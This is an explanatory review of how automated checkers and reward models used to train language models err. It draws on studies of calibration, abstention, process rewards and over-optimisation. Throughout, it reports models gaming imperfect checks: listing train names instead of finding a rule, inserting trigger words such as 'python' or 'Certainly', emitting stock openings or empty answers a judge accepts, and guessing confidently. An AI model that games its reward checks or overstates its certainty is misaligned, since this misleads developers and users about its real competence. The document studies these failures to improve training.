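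The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can recognise that π/4 and 45° are the same angle without a rule for converting units. Huang and colleagues compared language-model checkers with rule-based ones on the same four mathematics datasets. The table shows the lowest and highest result for each checker.

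| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (Math-Verify) | 0.988–0.999 | 0.877–0.953 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | 0.979–0.997 | 0.880–0.954 |
| General-verifier, a model trained to check answers | 0.980–0.997 | 0.958–0.983 |
| Rules first, then General-verifier on rejected answers | 0.980–0.997 | 0.976–0.996 |

The models' precision is almost as high as the rules', which seems to conflict with the false-positive rate of 33.6 per cent on MATH-500. This may be partly because precision also depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose a checker with the MATH-500 error rates is given 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. It accepts about 754 of the right answers and 34 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 0.96. With 500 of each, it accepts about 419 right answers and 168 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 0.71.

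Huang and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested the models only on answers that the rules had rejected, most of which were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's average precision was 0.84 and its recall was 0.51. General-verifier did better, at 0.90 and 0.86. Models face this harder task when developers use them as a second check after the rules.

Error rates also depend on which model writes the answers and how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers. As the models it checked became stronger, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32 to 83 per cent. It rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. Some model-based checkers accept answers with no content, and a policy can learn to exploit this during training.

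### Which way a checker errs

A checker can reject right answers because it requires something irrelevant, such as a particular notation or the exact wording of an error message. This is criterion contamination. It can also accept wrong answers because it ignores something relevant, such as how a program behaves on unusual inputs, which is criterion deficiency. The usual problem is contamination in answer-matching rules and deficiency in short test suites.

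Most of the exceptions fit this account. The rule that accepts 40,321 for 40,320 requires only that the numbers be close, so it can accept wrong answers, as a weak test does. Tests that developers write for their own patch can require details of that patch and so reject other correct patches, much as a strict answer key rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9 per cent of the tests language models wrote to repair faulty test suites were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

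Knowing who wrote a check is less informative by itself. The developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, and sometimes different tests for the same project cause these two errors. One automatic method generated all the extended MBPP tests, yet they catch real errors and also reject some good code.

The results for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, are harder to explain. Gupta and Joshi report that it accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones, the opposite of what they found for most model-based checkers. The wrong answers in that test were artificial and may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. The error rates also depend on the pass mark chosen for the reward model's score. Lowering it would let through more right answers and more wrong ones, without changing what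 the model had learned to check.

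## What right-or-wrong grading leaves out

A checker that judges every final answer correctly may still reward the wrong thing. If it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a lucky guess gets the same reward as knowledge, and a derivation with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. This criterion is deficient for developers who want a policy to admit ignorance or reason validly.

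### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses persist because the usual way of grading rewards them. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing right. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0. Under this grading, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

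Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 on average, one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2, and the 10 per cent guess loses 2.6. Kalai and colleagues want the rule to be included in the question, because a policy that makes mistakes cannot be best at every threshold unless it is given the threshold.

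Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which developers try to score well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to illustrate the problem.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score if an error costs 1 |
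|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8 per cent against 20.2), so a lack of knowledge does not explain its lower accuracy when it could abstain.

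Incentives explain only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues show that a new model should make such errors before anyone rewards it. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause these errors but says that they encourage guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that the theory includes two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to answer anyway, but does not measure them separately. Training experiments give more direct evidence about the incentive, because researchers can change the reward while keeping the starting model the same.

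### Rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (2025) compares the right-or-wrong reward with one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Abstention quickly fell to almost nothing under the right-or-wrong reward, while the model trained with the other reward continued to abstain on some questions.

The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. In the experiments in *KARL* (2026), it made abstention rise rapidly while accuracy fell. This happened because some groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, the abstentions always score above average, so training makes them more likely, and there is no right answer to reinforce instead. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that moderate rewards for abstaining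 reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

A fixed penalty also trains the policy to use one threshold for answering, but a user looking up a drug dose and a user doing a quiz want different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stated a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained model abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold.

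*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm. Many algorithms subtract the group's average from each reward, then divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains two abstentions and six errors. The abstentions are 0.75 above the average if the penalty for an error is 1 (a threshold of 0.5), and 6.75 above if it is 9 (a threshold of 0.9). Dividing by the standard deviation turns both figures into 1.73, so the policy gets no stronger push to abstain at the higher threshold. Most groups in training had only one or two distinct rewards, so most of the information about the threshold was lost.

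Their method, RLEC, omits the division. Since very large penalties would then dominate training, it gradually scales down all the rewards at high thresholds. Multiplying the three rewards by the same positive number does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated accuracy target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The policy therefore responded to the target but did not always meet it, since about a fifth of its answers were wrong at the 0.9 target.

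A high abstention rate does not show that a model is following a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. The models' inaccurate estimates of their own abilities do not fully explain this. When Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, the threshold still barely affected whether they gave it or abstained.

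According to the *Nature* paper, four larger commercial models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The *Nature* paper also acknowledges that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess too freely in ordinary use. A choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't cover a long answer with one false detail, or a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn".

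### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a policy can answer and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

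R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for judging forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward reaches its maximum, p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. An answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right averages a reward of 0.01 if the policy states a confidence of 0.1, but −0.63 if it states 0.9.

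The formula needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. Under the Brier score alone, a policy could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common way to score forecasts, can bring this problem back. An answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer sure to be wrong with zero confidence.

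Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
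|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (HotpotQA test) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Before training (mathematics test) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on its training tasks by less than one percentage point and greatly improved calibration. Right-or-wrong training worsened calibration on other tasks. RLCR's reward accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. When the researchers merely asked the HotpotQA model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

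Developers can get some of the same benefit without changing the reward, by training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. On HotpotQA this gave a calibration error of 0.07. In mathematics it matched RLCR's 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, it requires running two large models.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. RLEC, a later alternative to RLCR, trains a model to abstain. He et al. report that it was about as well calibrated as RLCR at 4 billion parameters and less often overconfident at 30 billion.

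Even with RLCR, the calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.21, which is large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question. A well-calibrated model can also make many errors. According to the *Nature* paper, a model that answers every question wrongly with zero stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Withholding doubtful answers may better protect users who ignore the stated confidence.

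### Right answers from wrong steps

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A grader that checks only the answer gives full marks. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a grading error only if the developers wanted valid reasoning and not just the right number.

Developers who want valid reasoning can use a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution, rather than an outcome reward model, which scores the whole solution by its final answer. According to *StepWiser* (2025), researchers first showed in 2023 that process rewards were clearly better for choosing the best of several solutions. But people had labelled every step in their dataset, PRM800K, and labelling by hand is too expensive for most larger or more varied datasets.

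There are two cheaper ways to label a step. One is to have a language model judge whether it is correct. The other is to have a model continue the solution from that step several times and use the share of completions that reach the known final answer as the label. Developers often turn this share into a yes-or-no label by counting the step as correct if at least one completion succeeds. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how to save computation by repeatedly halving the solution to find the first wrong step.

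Sampled completions measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, so an invalid step can score well. After the pupil crosses out the sixes, almost every completion will end with 1/4. Even if a flawed step leaves only a 10 per cent chance of recovery, at least one of eight completions will succeed 57 per cent of the time, and the step will be labelled "correct". A correct step can also be labelled "wrong". If the problem is so hard that only 5 per cent of completions succeed, all eight will fail 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸).

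In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Qwen, Alibaba's language-model group, compared the methods by labelling the same 860,000 solutions with sampled completions and with a model judge, then training a process reward model on each set of labels. They trained a third model on human labels from PRM800K. They tested all three models in two ways. On ProcessBench, each model had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. In the other test, each model chose among eight solutions, and the researchers checked only the final answer.

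| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

F1 combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on those that do not. The order of the three methods reverses between the two tests. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three methods, at 66.2 per cent. Still, a plausible explanation for the reversal is that a reward model that recognises flawed steps may reject a solution with a right answer, which counts against the model in a test of final answers.

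Zhang and colleagues examined such solutions separately. A reward model trained on an older set of sampled labels found the wrong step in 3.8 per cent of them, compared with 38.2 per cent for the one trained on human labels. The two models differed by less than one percentage point when compared on final answers alone.

Sampled labels gave the highest F1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (74.0, against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's), but the lowest on the much harder Omni-MATH problems (19.8, against 44.3 and 36.1). On Omni-MATH, the model trained on sampled labels accepted only 54.4 per cent of fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4 per cent. This fits the account of how sampled labels go wrong, because on hard problems many completions fail even when the step before them is right.

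The best way to combine step scores also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable score for the whole solution. But a sampled score is already an estimate of the whole solution's chance of success. If three successive steps each leave a 50 per cent chance of success, multiplying the scores gives 12.5 per cent, although the chance after the third step is still 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for models trained on sampled labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for the other models.

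Filtering improved the labels. It kept only solutions for which the judge and the sampled completions gave the same step as the first error, which removed about 60 per cent of the data. The reward model trained on the rest found errors much better than the one trained on all the labels from sampled completions, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

*SCAN* (2025) instead tries to reduce the noise in sampled labels. Eight completions give a rough estimate of the chance of reaching a correct final answer, and a million would only make that estimate more precise. Rewarding that chance is sensible if a developer cares only about final answers, but it is the wrong target if users will check or reuse the reasoning.

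Scoring steps directly can fail too, by rewarding wording instead of logic. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained on a process reward model lost 43 per cent of its gain in reward once the researchers rephrased its answers.

### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

A deficient check can also reward an answer that avoids the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that each describe several trains and their cars, and label every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", and write it as a short logic program. Many programs can express the same rule, so the checker runs the program and tests whether it predicts every label.

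A program that just lists the eastbound trains ("train0 is eastbound" and so on) also predicts every label. The checker confirms that the labels match, but it doesn't test whether the program contains a rule. Some outputs were plain lists of this kind. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, as in "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name, kept the colours and other features the same, and ran the same program again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The table shows results for some of the models on 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them hard.

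| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Most shortcuts occurred on the harder puzzles. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts but also many more real solutions. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because none of the models they classed as trained without it produced any. This comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models produced no shortcuts even though they went through RLVR. The difference between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same training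 for longer.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, using the original checker to reward one and the renamed puzzles to reward the other. With the original checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Scores on the original puzzles then kept rising while scores on the renamed ones levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. With the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The two runs differed only in the checker, so the label check probably caused the shortcuts, although the experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle.

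Renaming removes the reward for lists of names, but a program could still describe each eastbound train in enough detail to pick it out, for example "one short red car and two long blue ones", and join the descriptions with "or". This program would pass after any renaming because the trains' features stay the same. To catch it, developers would have to limit the program's length or test it on trains the policy has not seen.

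## How a wrong target becomes trained behaviour

A reward that is slightly wrong about each answer can still produce a badly wrong policy. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely at every step, so a weak preference for an irrelevant feature can make that feature common even if it was rare at first. The final effect depends on how much extra reward the feature earns compared with the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

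### How a small preference grows

Let b stand for β, the strength of the drift penalty in RLHF, π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of writing answer y, and π(y) for the trained policy's probability. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) − b × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve this average. That is true only if the expression above has the same value for every answer, since otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability towards answers where it is higher. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

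π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same formula as an idealised version of this kind of training.

Now suppose that answers with some feature earn c more than otherwise similar answers without it. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z, which leaves

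odds of the feature after training = odds before × exp(c/b)

If 1 per cent of the starting model's answers have the feature, the odds of the feature are 1 to 99. With c = 0.5 and b = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them to 1.5 to 1, so about 60 per cent of answers have the feature.

| Penalty strength (b) | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the feature, starting from 1% |
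|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 means that raters choose the answer with the feature 62 per cent of the time. The labels show only a modest preference for the feature, yet it ends up in most of the policy's answers.

The formula treats good and bad features alike. A stronger penalty limits padding, but it also limits a useful warning that earns the same extra reward. Because training multiplies the existing odds, a feature that the starting model never produces stays at zero probability.

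A reward can also look valid on the starting model's answers and fail once training changes them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The model writes two of them 49 per cent of the time each, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. It writes the third, whose acceptability is 0.4, only 2 per cent of the time. The reward gives 60 per cent of its weight to acceptability and 40 per cent to a spurious quality. The third answer has so much of that quality that it scores highest, despite being the least acceptable. Before training, the reward still correlates positively with acceptability because the third answer is so rare, but training then makes that answer common.

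The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but real training usually stops before reaching it. Some developers also set b to zero, which leaves only the length of training to limit the drift.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

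They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the drift from the starting model (its Kullback–Leibler divergence), these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

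reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. Larger policies drifted just as far from the starting model before the gold score peaked. A drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

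Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold score then rises half as much as the proxy score, however high the proxy score goes. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was involved.

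The gold model stands in for the raters, so the curves show how far a proxy departs from the raters' applied criterion, but not how far that criterion departs from the intended target. If the gold model had given a higher score to the long, kind heartburn answer, a proxy that matched its scoring perfectly would have shown no over-optimisation.

Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to results from direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline in these methods can begin before the policy has gone through its training data once.

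One explanation is that the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, for this reason, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. Developers can collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey, this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

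Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If K is the permitted drift, M the number of comparisons and σ the spread of true rewards among answers, then the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

when every compared answer is relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons lifts it by only 37 per cent.

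The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, but a real reward model depends on features that answers share. Aouad and colleagues' experimental results still fitted the predicted shape. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gains, while M itself explained 57.1 per cent. The logarithm of M did almost as well as its square root, at 99.0 per cent. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, and their gold standard was again a model.

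### Random errors

The effect of a verifier's errors depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose first that it cannot, because the errors are random. Let p be the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − n and a wrong one earns p. If a share s of the policy's answers are right, its average reward is

p + (1 − p − n) × s

J = 1 − p − n is how much more reward a right answer receives than a wrong one, on average. Subtracting the group average removes the constant p, so the remaining training signal is proportional to J. With p = 0.2 and n = 0.1, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy still learns, but more slowly. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and if J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average.

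Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping the test results. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of new problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
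| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. But J alone does not determine how much damage errors do, because at J = 0.3 false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues also predict that any policy with a positive J will eventually reach the same accuracy as one trained without errors, but their runs of 1,410 steps were too short to confirm this.

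The prediction also requires training without a drift penalty. J replaces c in the amplification formula because J is the extra reward for being right. Suppose a policy starts with 20 per cent of its answers right and b is 0.2. The best policy is right 97 per cent of the time if J is 1, but only 53 per cent if J is 0.3. Rad and colleagues reach the same general conclusion for an algorithm that also divides rewards by their standard deviation: with a penalty, random errors lower final accuracy as well as slowing training.

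Some models tolerate a surprising amount of noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 when researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 per cent, even though J was then 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

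### Errors that a policy can trigger

A verifier may instead make a mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. The false-positive rate then changes during training, because the policy can produce the feature more often. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier, added one kind of error at a time and trained two models for 500 steps.

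| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, sums correct | OLMo3-7B, sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
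| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent of the sums right. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than accepting answers that contained one particular word, even though few answers contained that word at the start. When training began, J for the word rule was close to 1, but as the word spread, the false-positive rate approached 1 and J approached 0.

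The two trigger words had different results because they came with different behaviour. A model that learned to say "Certainly" put the word at the start and then solved the sum mostly as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer received the full reward, so the reward could drive no further improvement and accuracy levelled off. A model that learned to say "python" wrote some code and then made up the code's output, so the reward strengthened a way of answering that got the sum wrong.

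To test this explanation, the researchers trained OLMo with 51 three-word triggers. For each trigger, they calculated the conditional advantage, which is how far above or below average the perfect checker scored the starting model's answers containing that phrase. Four of the triggers show the pattern.

| Trigger | Starting answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final true reward (maximum 1) |
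|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A common phrase that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. A rarer phrase that accompanied wrong answers tended to die out, because correct answers also earned reward and crowded it out. Phrases that accompanied correct answers spread, and accuracy levelled off.

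The starting model also has to produce the trigger for the wrong target to become trained behaviour. When the researchers repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word during training and learned as well as it did with a perfect checker.

Making the checker's error less consistent also protected the policy. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models did not exploit the error and training was close to normal. Egashira and colleagues give no reason for this. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a low conditional advantage, but that figure comes from the perfect checker and does not depend on how often the faulty one errs. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer containing "python" received an average reward of 0.5, less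 than a model could get by learning to add. This explanation is incomplete, because at the start, when only about a fifth of answers were right, using "python" would have brought more reward.

The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the trained models would perform. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

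False negatives that the policy can avoid are less harmful to accuracy, but they still shape behaviour. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that got its answers past the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the trigger remained common, and the models learned to combine it with correct work.

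### Leaky tests in practice

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors to be easy to trigger, whereas Zhang studied errors that already existed in the original MBPP tests. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one set for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extended tests. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, including a margin of 1.5 percentage points for an important loss of accuracy.

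After 400 steps, models trained on the original tests had collected 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the extended tests. Both groups of models had improved, and on new tasks the first group was only 0.20 points less accurate than the second (upper bound 0.75 points). The inflated reward therefore overstated progress but did little measurable damage to the policy.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not grow during training, even after 800 steps. It would have grown if the policy had been learning to exploit the gaps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training mostly continued to reward them. On the task with the largest number of persistent errors, no two of the 55 confirmed wrong programs were the same.

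In about 12 per cent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the extended tests, so training reinforced only faulty programs and the model could have learned from their errors. But a mistake that passes the tests for one task usually earns no reward on another, whereas "python" earned a reward on every sum. This probably explains much of the contrast between the two experiments.

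The result covers three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and short programs. On the 47 new tasks whose own tests were leaky, models trained on the original tests improved 1.60 points less. However, Zhang found this difference after seeing the data, and it did not clearly replicate in the other two models.

Some natural verifiers do make errors that a policy can exploit on any prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that accepted answers consisting only of a stock opening. A policy trained against it answered "Thought Process:" 94 per cent of the time. In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In a milder case, a weak verifier gave answers more false credit for unmet rubric criteria as training went on.

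### Gains from random rewards

If J is zero, a policy should learn nothing. But Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi, who give these figures, consider the cause unsettled.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping could improve a model's accuracy even when the reward carries no information. Clipping is a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much an answer's probability can change in one step. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so answers that are already common can gain more in absolute terms. This could improve accuracy if the model's most common way of solving problems is also a good one.

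Other researchers suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards may then have made Qwen more likely to recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found similar signs of memorised answers in Qwen3-8B but none in the Llama and OLMo models used for comparison.

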